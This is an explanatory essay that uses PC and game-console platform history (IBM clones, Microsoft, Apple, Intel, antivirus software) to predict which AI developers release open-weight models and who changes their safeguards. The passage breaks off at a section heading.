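# Do the PC and game-console platform wars predict which AI developers release open-weight models, and what safety modifications follow?

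## What do platforms and AI models have in common?

Some frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, publish their models so that anyone can download, run and change them. Others keep their models on their own computers and sell access. Makers of personal computers and game consoles faced a comparable choice in the 1980s and 1990s, when they had to decide how far outsiders could build on their machines and on what terms. Economists and strategy scholars drew on the contests between these companies, the "platform wars", to develop a theory of when the owner of a technology opens it up and what outsiders then make with it.

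Two claims about AI follow from that theory. The first is that a developer's market position predicts whether it will publish its models, much as a computer or console maker's position shaped how far it opened its machine. The second is that the record of outside work on PCs and consoles predicts who will strengthen a published model's safeguards and who will remove them. Safeguards are the training and filters that lead a model to refuse dangerous requests, and outsiders who hold the model can alter them. Both claims depend on how closely a model resembles an operating system or a console.

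### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and predicts what should come next, piece by piece, by combining the input arithmetically with a very large set of stored numbers called weights. The weights encode what the model has learned in training, according to a July 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. During training, the developer runs the model over text that can amount to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and a program automatically adjusts the weights until the output comes close to what the developer wants.

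The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But the finished model is a set of files that cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run it.

People who download an open-weight model can also change it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, or a university might use text in a language that the original training data barely covered. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights as less precise numbers, pruning deletes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. All of these methods produce what is called a derivative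 model. NTIA noted that such changes usually take far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and that the same techniques can be used for harmful purposes as well as useful ones. A safety modification is a change that adds, adjusts or removes a model's safeguards.

According to NTIA, publishing the weights also lets users run the model on their own or rented machines, which matters to a bank or clinic that does not want to send its data to the developer. NTIA also says that the developer can no longer see or moderate how people use the model, or take the weights back.

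### Degrees of openness

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale, which the *International AI Safety Report* divides into seven levels. The first four count as closed. At the first level are models that no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. At the second are models that people can use only through a particular application, such as the image generator Midjourney. At the third, the developer offers an application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software can send requests to the model and receive answers. The report's example is Anthropic's Claude 4. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model through the API, as they could with OpenAI's GPT-5, but the model is still closed because the developer keeps the weights.

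At the fifth level, developers make the weights available for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. These are open-weight models in the ordinary sense. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. A file of weights alone would not meet this definition and would be of little use.

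The top two levels add the training data and code, the lower one with restrictions on use and the higher one without. The term "open source" comes in at these levels, but people use it loosely. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. That definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. It also requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) points out.

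Few well-known models meet the definition of open source AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information the definition requires. The models that do come with data and code tend to come from research groups. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, names EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo as examples, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in between because Nvidia releases much but not all of the data. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, prefers "openness" to "open source AI" for describing what firms do, on the grounds that the formal definition is still in dispute and some of the firms would not meet it.

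The distinction between the fourth and fifth levels matters most for the comparison with platforms, because a person needs access to the weights to repurpose a model (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Missing data and code hamper a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does much more than they hamper a company that wants to adapt the model and sell the result. Foster adds that even partly open resources let outside firms cut costs, build skills and perhaps catch up.

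Openness is also a property of individual models rather than of companies. OpenAI sells GPT-5 through an interface but has published two gpt-oss models for download, so any prediction about which developers are open has to specify which of their models it covers.

### What a licence can restrict

A downloadable model can still come with conditions. Permissive licences, such as MIT (used by DeepSeek) and Apache 2.0 (used by Alibaba's Qwen), let people use, modify and sell a model if they keep the licence notice. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 models carry a permissive open-source licence, and 223 of them use Apache 2.0. Traditional open-source licences cannot forbid particular uses, because the Open Source Initiative's rules prohibit discrimination against fields of activity.

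Other developers write their own terms, which Lambert sorts into three kinds. Some licences set a revenue threshold. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement with companies that sell access to the model once their revenue passes $20 million. Some licences require branding. Meta, for example, asks that the names of derivatives include "Llama", though Lambert remarks that such terms have largely failed to become established. Other licences list forbidden uses.

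It is uncertain how enforceable these licence terms are, and courts have not tested many of them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* raises a more basic doubt, because open-source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, but a training program produced the weights. *Beyond the Binary* cites the allegation that Chinese military users used Meta's models although the licence explicitly prohibited it. A revenue clause is probably easier to enforce against a large cloud company with lawyers and assets than a use restriction is against someone who downloaded the files without telling anyone.

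### Platforms, complements and network effects

Gawer and Cusumano (2013), in *Industry Platforms and Ecosystem Innovation*, define an industry platform as a product, service or technology that gives outside firms a foundation for products of their own. Windows is one, and so is a game console. The outside products are complements, and the firms or people who make them, without owning the platform, are complementors. Two products are complements if higher sales of one raise demand for the other. Gawer and Cusumano also put this as a formula:

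V(A+B) = (1 + h) × (V(A) + V(B)), with h > 0

Here V is the value consumers place on a product. The formula means that they value A and B together more than the sum of what each is worth alone, and h is the difference. Consoles and games are an example, because each is worth little without the other.

Many platforms also have a network effect, meaning that they become more valuable to each user or complementor as more of them join. The court's findings of fact in the U.S. antitrust case against Microsoft describe this effect in the PC market (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). Applications cost a lot to write but very little to copy, so developers want as many buyers as they can get. They therefore wrote first for Windows, the operating system with the most users. Its more than 70,000 applications attracted more users, who in turn attracted more developers. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars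 trying to attract developers to its rival system, OS/2 Warp, but stopped trying in 1996. At its peak, OS/2 ran about 2,500 applications.

Consoles have the same loop between players and games. Clements and Ohashi measured it in the US video-game market and describe the pricing that goes with it. A console maker can sell the machine cheaply at first to build a base of owners. Those owners attract games, and a wide choice of games makes later buyers willing to pay more for the machine. The console maker also collects royalties on the games, so it earns more when more of them sell.

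Console makers could collect those royalties because they controlled which games would run. *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* (Rader, 1992), an appeals-court opinion, describes how Nintendo used chips to do this. Each console contained a "lock" chip, and each authorised cartridge contained a matching "key" chip that sent an unlocking message. Without that message, the game did not run. To get the key, an outside publisher had to accept Nintendo's licence, which, among other terms, limited each publisher to five new games a year.

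### The parts side by side

In 2023, Cusumano applied the idea to AI in *Generative AI as a New Innovation Platform*, published in Communications of the ACM. He likened large general-purpose models to operating systems. He described a chatbot such as ChatGPT as the product, and the API that let outside developers build on the same model as the platform. He cautioned that generative AI was "not a complete platform" but a powerful enabling technology. The table lists the correspondences and marks the loose ones.

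| PC or console | AI | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system or console | Model | Fair: outsiders build on both |
| Application or game | AI product that runs on a model | Close |
| Application or game | Derivative model | Loose: a derivative alters the core itself |
| Licence or lockout chip | Paid interface and its usage policy | Close, for closed models |
| Licence or lockout chip | Licence on downloadable weights | Loose: no technical lock stands behind the terms |
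| Clone maker | Inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells the use of them | Loose: a copied model needs no supplier |

The word "open" means different things for platforms and AI models. Gawer and Cusumano judge a platform's openness by how much outsiders can learn about its interfaces, what rules govern its use and what access costs. By those criteria, Windows was fairly open to application developers, although Microsoft kept the source code to itself. Outsiders could build on Windows, but Microsoft decided how the system developed. A paid API similarly lets outsiders build on a model while its developer keeps control, so a "closed" model can be quite an open platform. Publishing the weights also gives outsiders the model itself, so Linux, an operating system whose code volunteers around the world write and revise, is a better precedent for it than the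 Windows PC.

The analogy with games fails for derivatives because a game leaves the console unchanged, while a fine-tuned model is a new version of the original model. Like a complement, it may add to the original's value by bringing in users the developer would never have served. But it can also replace the original, which no game can do to a console. Because safeguards sit partly in the weights, a derivative can also lack protections that the original had. An outside product that only calls a closed model cannot remove those protections from the model itself, although clever prompts can sometimes get around them.

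Clone makers, which built computers compatible with another company's design, depended on Microsoft for Windows. Computer manufacturers in the 1990s saw no commercially viable alternative. IBM calculated in 1995 that its PC business would lose between 70% and 90% of its sales volume if it did not load Windows 95. Rivals could not easily imitate Windows either. IBM tried to reproduce its programming interfaces and failed, partly because Microsoft kept adding new ones. By contrast, an inference provider that has downloaded a model does not depend on further deliveries from the developer. It has an exact and complete copy that keeps working whatever the developer does next, although it may owe the developer money under the licence and has no claim on the next version.

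Serving a model quickly and reliably requires chips, memory, networking and software. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) makes this point as part of a wider argument that customers mostly buy assembled systems, such as chat assistants or coding agents, and that these systems earn larger margins than the models inside them. Even an open-weight model of frontier quality therefore replaces only part of what a closed developer sells.

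## When does platform theory expect an owner to open up?

A developer that publishes its weights gives up income, so a theory of openness has to explain what it gets in return. West (2003), in *How open is open enough?*, describes the choice as a tension between adoption, which is the uptake of a technology by buyers and outside firms, and appropriability, which is the owner's ability to keep the returns from it. Generous terms attract users and makers of complementary products but reduce the owner's share of the returns. Strict terms protect that share but can discourage adoption, and West notes that the computer industry has many examples of well-protected inventions that earned little because few people adopted them.

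The economist David Teece set out much of this reasoning in 1986. In West's summary, an innovator's profit depends on how well patents, secrecy or hard-to-copy know-how protect the innovation. Without that protection, the innovator has to rely on speed, timing and luck. Many innovations also need complementary assets, as a computer needs software and printers. Outsiders often have to tailor these assets to one innovation, so its owner shares some of the returns to persuade them. For a model developer, the complementary assets include data centres, a sales force and the products that run on the model. A developer that owns them can make money even from a model that anyone may copy.

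West compared three computer makers, Apple, IBM and Sun, that had built their businesses on closed platforms and later turned partly to open source. He concluded that firms prefer a closed platform whenever they can sustain one, but that perhaps only one or two market leaders can. The others start sharing technology because their sales are too small to pay for their own research, their customers insist on open standards, the market has already settled on an open standard, or they decide to earn their money from a different layer of the system.

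Apple and Sun compromised in different ways. Apple released the lower layers of its Mac OS X operating system with full rights, but held back roughly 75% of it, including the graphical interface that customers paid for. Sun published all the source code of Java and Solaris, but under a licence that required royalties for commercial redistribution. An AI developer can likewise publish a small model and keep its largest one private, or publish a model under a licence that restricts its rivals. West warned that his findings might not apply to new entrants with no earlier platform to build on, and several leading AI developers are in that position.

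### Why firms want their complements cheap

*Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by the software developer Joel Spolsky, explains why a company might pay to develop software and then give it away. Demand for a product rises when the price of its complements, the products people use with it, falls. For example, cheaper flights to Miami fill more hotel rooms there. A company therefore gains if its complements sell at the "commodity price", the low price that results when many competitors offer indistinguishable goods. IBM, which was turning into a consulting company, spent millions on open-source business software because its consultants earned fees for making such software work. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell software for web servers.

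By the same reasoning, a company that sells chips, cloud computing or advertising can gain from cheap AI models, while a company that sells only access to its own model cannot. Gawer and Cusumano describe a similar case in mobile phones, where Google gave away its Android operating system and earned money from search advertising. They observe that companies without such income, such as Nokia, found it hard to compete with a free product.

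Companies do not always follow this logic. Sun sold hardware, so it had good reason to make software cheap. But it also promoted Java, which let the same program run on any machine and so made Sun's hardware easier to replace with a competitor's. Joel on Software attributes this to Sun's hatred of Microsoft, and concedes that Netscape's managers may simply have gone along with what their programmers wanted. These concessions point to a weakness in the argument, because almost any company that gives something away also sells something that could pass for a complement. A fair test has to identify what a company earned money from before it published its model.

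### What a firm gains and loses by opening a module

Spolsky's argument leaves out the cost of creating a free competitor. *Mixed Source* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2009) includes it in a mathematical model of a firm that sells software with a service, such as support. The software has a base module, worth a, which is useful alone, and an extensions module, worth b, which is useless without a base. The service multiplies the software's value by z, so the complete package has quality a × b × z, where each number is greater than 1. Customers differ in how much they care about quality, and each buys the product that offers the best value at its price.

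When the firm opens a module, users improve it, and its value rises by a factor of (1 + σq), where q is the share of customers who use the module and σ (sigma) is the strength of user innovation. Opening the base also has a cost, because anyone can then use it without paying. Opening only the extensions has no such cost as long as nobody else offers a base to run them on.

If there is no free product, the firm maximizes profit by setting a price at which half the customers buy, and that profit is a quarter of the quality of its package. If there is a free product, customers pay only for the extra quality of the paid version, so the profit is a quarter of that extra quality. An open base reaches every customer, so q = 1, while extensions to a closed base reach only the half who buy. The table applies the resulting formulas to an invented firm with a = 2 and b = 3.

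| What the firm opens | Profit | σ = 0.2, z = 1.5 | σ = 1, z = 1.5 | σ = 2, z = 1.5 | σ = 0.2, z = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | abz/4 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 9.00 |
| Extensions | abz(1 + σ/2)/4 | **2.48** | 3.38 | 4.50 | 9.90 |
| Base | a(1 + σ)(bz − 1)/4 | 2.10 | **3.50** | 5.25 | 10.20 |
| Both | ab(1 + σ)²(z − 1)/4 | 1.08 | 3.00 | **6.75** | **10.80** |

When users contribute little and the service adds little, the firm should open only its extensions. As user innovation grows, the firm should open the base and eventually everything. When the service is valuable (last column), the firm should open everything even if users contribute little, because the free version lacks the service and is a poor substitute for what the firm sells. A 2008 study by Fosfuri, Giarratana and Luzzi, cited by Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, provides some statistical support for this. It found that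 firms with more hardware patents and trademarks were more likely to take part in open source.

The weights of an AI model correspond to the base, since people can use them without any of the developer's other products. The formulas probably overstate what a developer gains by publishing the weights. In the formulas, every improvement by users also improves the firm's own product, whereas a fine-tuned derivative leaves the developer's model unchanged. The developer benefits only if it can use what it learns from the derivative in its next model.

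Competition from an outside open project can make a firm more closed. If a free base already exists, users can combine it with any extensions the firm opens, so opening them strengthens a competitor. Suppose a = 2, b = 3.5 and σ = 0.2, and the outside project's base and extensions are worth 1 and 2. Under the formulas, the firm should then keep everything closed unless z exceeds about 1.57, and open everything only if z exceeds 3.25. Without the outside project, the same firm would open at least one of its modules at any value of z. If the outside modules are better than the firm's own, however, the firm should adopt them and sell its service around them. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes give IBM's support for Linux as an example.

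Another version of the model has two competing firms, one with better software than the other. It assumes that neither firm earns anything from a service (z = 1), and the authors had to solve it numerically, so the results hold for the values they tried. Similar rivals choose different business models in this version, because firms with nearly identical products drive each other's prices down. If one opens a module and improves its product with users' help, the other does better by staying closed and keeping the products different than by adopting the same module.

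When the gap in quality is wide, the weaker firm wants to narrow it and would adopt any module the stronger firm opened. The stronger firm therefore stays closed unless user innovation is strong enough to make up for the tougher competition. The weaker firm has less to fear from opening. At least one firm always opens something if the weaker firm chooses first, but both may stay closed if the stronger firm does.

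These results partly support the idea that laggards open more readily. Between two similar firms, the stronger one opens if it moves first. If the stronger firm moves first and stays closed, the weaker firm never opens its base, only its extensions. This version of the model therefore never produces a closed leader followed by a laggard that publishes its weights. Income from a service would make opening more attractive, as Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes note, so a laggard probably opens only if it also has a complement to sell. Cause and effect may also run the other way. In a related model by Llanes and de Elejalde (2009), firms that start out identical end up as a few large closed firms and many small open ones.

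### Opening by degrees

An owner can also encourage outside work without giving its core product away. Intel made only one component of the PC but came to influence how the whole machine developed. It supplied nearly 85% of PC microprocessors in 2001, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Elements of Platform Leadership*. Even so, David Johnson, a director of Intel's architecture laboratory, called its dependence on other companies a "desperate situation", because a better processor was worthless unless others innovated to match it. Gawer and Cusumano studied how Intel and several other companies responded, and derived four "levers" that a platform owner can use.

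The first lever is the firm's scope, meaning which complements it makes itself. Intel began making chipsets and motherboards when outside producers were too slow to support its new processors. A model developer has to decide whether to build its own chatbot or coding agent, or leave such products to its customers.

The second is product technology, which includes how easily outsiders can attach their products to the platform and what they pay to do so. Gawer and Cusumano list 16 Intel projects from 1997 and 1998, including the USB connector. Intel shared its intellectual property for low royalties from the start in 14 of them and later in the other two. It could do this because it made its money on processors. A model developer can offer an API, add a fine-tuning service or publish the weights, but only publishing the weights gives away the equivalent of Intel's processor.

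The third lever is the platform owner's relations with complementors, including programmes that encourage them to invest. For example, a model developer can offer free credits, keep its prices stable and give notice before it retires a model.

The fourth is internal organisation. Intel separated groups whose interests conflicted and kept its laboratory neutral so that partners would trust it. A developer that sells an API can see which of its customers' uses are growing, and those customers will want assurance that the developer does not pass this knowledge to its own product teams.

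*Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (Kevin Boudreau, 2010) compares two ways of opening a platform, using data on 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004. Some owners granted access, which let independent hardware companies build devices for the platform. Others also gave up some control over the platform itself. Greater access sped up the development of new devices as much as fivefold, depending on how much access the owner granted and how it carried out the policy. Giving up control brought a further gain about a tenth as large.

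Boudreau's results suggest that a developer can get most of the benefit of outside work by selling access through an API. But Boudreau counted new devices, which is weak evidence of whether the owners made money. And some valuable outside work, such as running a model on a hospital's own computers, requires the weights, which an API doesn't provide. Publishing the weights could therefore add more than the handheld figures suggest.

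### When the owner competes with its complementors

Outsiders also have to expect to profit from their work. Gawer and Cusumano write that a platform must be open enough for outside companies, or complementors, to make money from what they build on it. They also cite Boudreau's finding that, beyond some number, more complementors discourage others from joining. But some people contribute for reasons other than sales. West cites Kogut and Metiu (2001), who found that more than 70% of contributors to Linux and the web server Apache had made only one change. West takes this as a sign that many users contribute only to fix a problem that matters a great deal to them.

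A platform owner may also enter a successful complementor's market or squeeze its profits. Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, studied how Intel dealt with complementors' fear of this. Intel believed that it lacked the capabilities to enter every market for complements, so it needed other companies to invest in them. Because those companies had good reason to worry, Intel used its organisational structure and internal processes to commit itself to restraint. It was also selective about which markets it entered. For example, it entered the market for connectors but gave away the related intellectual property, which let it keep control of the PC's architecture while others still had reason to build on it.

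Later research on Android apps found mixed effects when a platform owner enters a market served by outside developers. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* followed 6,620 apps around Google's move into photography apps in 2015 and found a substantial increase in innovation by outside developers. *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* found that developers changed what they created and how they earned money when Google threatened to enter. Google may have pushed some of them into less lucrative areas, though it may also have reduced wasteful duplication. The two findings are compatible, since developers can innovate more and still earn less. If AI works the same way, a developer that launches its own coding agent may change what outsiders build on its model without necessarily stopping them from building on it.

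### Six predictions

These arguments lead to six predictions about frontier developers. Each assumes other things are equal, and several are inferences beyond what the original authors tested.

1. Laggards open more than leaders. The relevant measure is a developer's distance to the frontier, meaning how far its best model trails the best one available, in test scores or in months. A laggard has fewer paying customers to lose. It would count against this prediction if developers at the frontier published their best models as often as those behind it. A leader that publishes only a smaller or older model would not be a counterexample.

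2. Firms that earn from a complement open the model. Sellers of chips, cloud computing or advertising should publish more than companies that live on model access alone. The prediction fails if the two groups publish equally often, or if the companies with the most to gain from cheap models keep theirs closed. A complement counts only if the company was already earning money from it when it published.

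3. Owners grant access before control. Developers should offer a model through an API first and publish its weights later, if at all. Boudreau measured the effects of opening rather than the order in which owners did it, so this is an inference from the finding that access brings most of the gain. Evidence against it would be developers that regularly publish the weights of their best models before they offer an API, or without ever offering one.

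4. Owners close again when they lead or lose their returns. West and Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes both point out that an owner cannot take back what it has disclosed, so a developer can close only its later models. It should do so once it can sustain a closed business, or once inference providers earn the money that it had hoped to earn from an open model. Falling behind in quality should have the opposite effect. The prediction fails if developers take the lead, or lose their customers to companies that serve their own models, and still publish the next model on the same terms.

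5. Complementors come where they can earn. Outside work should concentrate on models that have many users and whose terms let outsiders keep what they make. It would count against this if most of the work went into models that offered little prospect of income, or if unpaid contributors did most of it on any model that interested them.

6. Owners absorb the complements that matter most. Developers should build or buy the few products that bring in the most revenue or decide whether customers choose their model, and leave the rest to others. The prediction fails if outside companies keep the most valuable products for years while the developer has the money and skill to enter. It also fails if developers enter minor markets as readily as major ones.

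## What happened when PC makers opened their platforms?

In 1980 IBM held about 40% of the world computer market but had no product in the personal computer segment, which was projected to grow 40% a year. An internal study had found that if IBM bought parts through its normal channels, they alone would cost more than the target retail price of a personal computer, according to *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026), a history of the launch. IBM's chief executive, Frank Cary, therefore set up a separate unit in Boca Raton, Florida, and gave it a month to write a proposal and a year to deliver a computer.

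With so little time, the team bought nearly everything from outside. Intel supplied the processor, Tandon the disk drives and Zenith the power supplies. For an operating system, IBM first approached Digital Research, the maker of the popular CP/M, but they could not agree on terms. Microsoft then supplied a near-copy of CP/M written by a small Seattle company, and in July 1981 bought all the rights to it for $50,000. IBM's licence was not exclusive, so Microsoft could sell it to other computer makers as MS-DOS. *Networks and innovation in a modular system* (Langlois and Robertson, 1992) calls this a bold move by IBM, which wanted its system to dominate the industry. IBM also published the technical details that outsiders needed to write software and build accessories.

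The IBM PC went on sale on 12 August 1981. Corporate planners had cut the three-year sales target to 200,000, but IBM sold about a million. By 1984 the PC division had more than $4 billion in revenue and would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012, *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*).

### How rivals copied the one part IBM owned

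A competitor could buy the same processor from Intel and the same operating system from Microsoft, but not the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program on a chip that connects the operating system to the hardware. IBM had written the BIOS itself and published the design, which put it under copyright. IBM sued Corona, Eagle and a Taiwanese firm for infringement when they released early clones.

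But copyright protects code, not its function, so a competitor could lawfully write a different program that did the same job. Phoenix Technologies did this in 1983 and 1984 with programmers who had never read IBM's manuals (History of Information, *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*), then licensed the result to clone makers. Compaq wrote its own version and sold more than $150 million worth of its portable PC in the first year, according to the Computer History Museum. More than 20 clones were on the market by March 1983. An open-weight developer's rivals don't need to do this work, because they can download the model itself.

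The clones ran the same programs as IBM's machine, so every new application for the IBM PC also made the clones more useful. Buyers tested compatibility by running the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Flight Simulator, both of which depended on quirks of IBM's hardware, according to Communications of the ACM's *The IBM PC* (2012). Companies such as Apricot and DEC, which sacrificed compatibility to try to improve on IBM's design, failed to win buyers.

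Assembling a PC soon became a business that almost anyone could enter. Langlois and Robertson cite a 1986 estimate that final assembly added only $10 to the cost of a machine. There was little profit in assembly and more in the parts that every assembler needed but few companies could supply. West and Dedrick (2001), in *Open Source Standardization*, describe how Microsoft and Intel each kept control of one layer of the PC and encouraged competition in the others. Cheaper clones hurt IBM but increased sales of MS-DOS and Intel processors.

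### Why the PS/2 did not win control back

In 1986 Compaq moved ahead of IBM, whose new machines it had previously waited to copy. Its Deskpro 386 put Intel's latest processor into the design of IBM's PC/AT before IBM had a machine with that chip. IBM responded in April 1987 by replacing its whole range with the Personal System/2, or PS/2. The new machines had a heavily patented bus, the set of connections through which expansion cards exchange data with the rest of the computer. IBM called the bus Micro Channel and expected clone makers to pay to use it.

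Many people in the industry thought this would work. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft called the PS/2 "the computer architecture for the next decade", and an analyst at the research firm Gartner said clone makers would have to match it to keep their corporate customers.

The plan failed because customers could stay with the old design. Existing expansion cards did not fit a Micro Channel slot, so switching meant buying new ones. The new bus made it easier to reach data on large IBM computers, but few PC buyers needed that yet. IBM also withdrew the PC/AT, its best-selling model, while other companies kept making machines of the same design. In 1988 Compaq and other clone makers announced their own faster bus, EISA, which accepted the old cards. IBM could not cut these companies off because they bought their processors and operating systems elsewhere.

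Bresnahan and colleagues put more of the blame on IBM's internal organisation. At first the PC unit reported directly to the chief executive and ignored many company procedures. As it grew, it clashed with the rest of IBM. Its sales through shops such as Sears earned IBM's own salespeople no commission, and when its home computer, the PCjr, flopped, managers of the mainframe business feared for the company's reputation. The unit lost its remaining independence in January 1985. From then on, its products had to suit the mainframe business as well as PC buyers, and they came out late and at high prices. Bresnahan and colleagues do not call this bad management, because the two businesses shared the company's reputation and its ties to corporate customers but needed to use them in conflicting ways, so any arrangement would have hurt one of them. If IBM had remained the dominant maker of PCs,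 they write, it would have held a position like Intel's, with some competition from clones but large returns from controlling the hardware design.

The authors admit that it is hard to say what would have happened otherwise. The two explanations are compatible, since IBM's slow and expensive products gave customers a reason to leave, and the open design let them buy compatible machines from other companies. A company whose product others can copy has to improve it faster than they do, and IBM had stopped doing so by 1986.

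IBM's share of worldwide PC sales fell from 17.9% in 1989 to 13.1% in 1992, then rose to 13.6% in 1993, according to figures from the research firm Dataquest reported by Tech Monitor. IBM had lost first place by 1994. In the last quarter of 1996, Compaq led with 10.9% to IBM's 10.1%, according to another firm's figures, also reported by Tech Monitor. So no PC maker then held as large a share as IBM had in 1989.

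Microsoft had more than 80% of its market by the time of its 1998 antitrust trial, according to Parker and Van Alstyne (2013), in *Innovation, Openness & Platform Control*. Its Windows 3.0, released in 1990, ran on top of MS-DOS, so users could keep their existing programs. Microsoft also charged outside developers less than a third of what Apple charged for programming tools. Bresnahan and colleagues note that Microsoft began to act like the owner of a proprietary standard only after it had established one, whereas IBM tried to collect fees on a standard that nobody had yet adopted. Intel also gained influence over hardware. In 1996 it introduced a new layout for the PC's main circuit board, and *Communications of the ACM* describes it as the first company since IBM with the power to make such a change succeed.

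### Apple's clones and the partly open strategies

Apple kept the Macintosh hardware and operating system to itself until 1995, when it began to license the system to a few other manufacturers, including Power Computing. By then Microsoft was about to release Windows 95, which removed much of the Mac's advantage in ease of use. Apple had hoped these clones would enlarge the market for Macs, but they sold largely to people who already used Macs and undercut Apple's most profitable machines.

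Steve Jobs ended the Macintosh clone programme after returning to run Apple in 1997. The licences covered version 7 of the operating system, and Apple declined to extend most of them to version 8. It also bought Power Computing's Macintosh business for $100 million in stock. Apple could stop the clones because their makers depended on it for the next version of the software, whereas Compaq did not depend on IBM in this way. This partly fits the expectation that platform owners close their platforms again when they lose their returns, although Apple was losing ground at the time.

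West is cautious about the common view that Apple should have licensed the Mac in the 1980s, before Windows became established. West's reason is that Apple made many other mistakes in those years, including nearly $2 billion of unsuccessful spending on new technology and new markets. The clones of 1995 don't show whether earlier licensing would have helped either, because Apple launched them when its position was already weak.

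By the late 1990s Apple, IBM and Sun, the three companies in West's study, were all under pressure from Microsoft, which helps explain their partly open strategies. Apple published only the lower layers of Mac OS X, which were of little use to most people without the rest. An independent project to develop the published code had only 48 identifiable contributors outside Apple by December 2002. West concludes that by opening so little, Apple also limited the help it could get from outsiders.

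IBM went furthest. Its strategists at first opposed Linux because it threatened sales of IBM's own profitable systems, and programmers at IBM Germany adapted it to the company's mainframes without approval. In 2000 IBM announced that it would support Linux on all its servers, and planned to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001. Linux brought in consulting work and gave software developers one set of interfaces across IBM's whole range.

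Sun treated its products differently according to how well they were doing. It kept control of Java and Solaris through its licence terms. But in 2000 it released all the code for StarOffice, a competitor to Microsoft Office that it had acquired in 1999 for $73.5 million and that lagged badly in features and reliability. This fits the theory's prediction that laggards open up, though here the laggard was a product rather than a whole company. West's study ended in 2002, so it shows what the three companies chose but provides little evidence of whether those choices succeeded.

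### Antivirus software on someone else's platform

The PC's openness also let outsiders write harmful programs for it. MS-DOS gave every program full control of the machine, so a virus could alter other programs or the disk the computer started from. Brain, written by two brothers in Pakistan in 1986, spread this way on floppy disks and was the first widespread virus for the IBM PC. But antivirus programs had the same access to memory and disks, and their makers did not need Microsoft's permission to sell them.

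Microsoft had little reason to compete in antivirus software at first. Computer makers paid it for MS-DOS because of the applications that ran on it, and better protection would probably not have sold many more copies. Antivirus software also needed constant work, because it recognised viruses by comparing files with a list of known code, and someone had to keep adding to the list.

Users bore most of the cost of securing the PC, and outside firms earned the income. John McAfee started his company in 1987 and distributed its virus scanner as shareware, which people could copy freely and try before paying, and businesses bought licences for it. Symantec sold Norton AntiVirus in shops from 1991. Both companies later moved to yearly subscriptions and paid PC makers to install trial versions on new machines. Antivirus software is the nearest PC precedent for guard models, which screen another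 model's inputs and outputs.

Microsoft's first attempt at antivirus software had little effect on these companies. Microsoft included a scanner from Central Point Software in MS-DOS 6 in 1993 but left it out of Windows 95. The company became more serious about antivirus software after internet worms such as Code Red and Nimda infected large numbers of Windows machines in 2001, when poor security had begun to damage its reputation with business customers. It bought a Romanian company's antivirus technology in 2003 and launched a paid security service, OneCare, in 2006. In 2009 it replaced OneCare with a free product, Security Essentials. Windows 8, released in 2012, included full antivirus protection called Windows Defender, which switched itself off if the user installed a competing product.

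Parker and Van Alstyne list web browsing, encryption and disk defragmentation among the outside innovations that Microsoft absorbed into Windows. Microsoft did not build antivirus software into Windows until 2012, about 25 years after the first products appeared. It had the money and skill to do so for most of that time, which counts against the idea that platform owners quickly take over the most important complements. Outside antivirus firms survived after 2012, chiefly by selling more advanced monitoring to businesses, and Microsoft now competes with them in that market too.

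The companies also fought over access to the kernel, the core of the operating system, where code can do almost anything. Antivirus makers had been modifying the Windows kernel to intercept suspicious actions. In 2005 Microsoft added a feature usually called PatchGuard to 64-bit Windows. It shuts the computer down if it detects such changes. Microsoft argued that malware used the same methods and that the changes made Windows unstable. Symantec and McAfee replied that the feature would weaken their products and favour Microsoft's, and they complained to the European Commission. In October 2006 Microsoft agreed to provide approved interfaces instead, and in 2009 it committed to giving outside security companies the same access to Windows as its own security products had.

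The argument over kernel access resumed on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which ran in the kernel, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. In 2025 Microsoft began testing a way for security products to work outside the kernel. Both sides had a reasonable case, because kernel access helped outside firms protect users but also let one firm's mistake crash millions of computers. An AI developer that sells access through an API must also decide how much outside security firms may see. Once it has published a model's weights, it can no longer restrict their access to that model.

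### Who kept the returns

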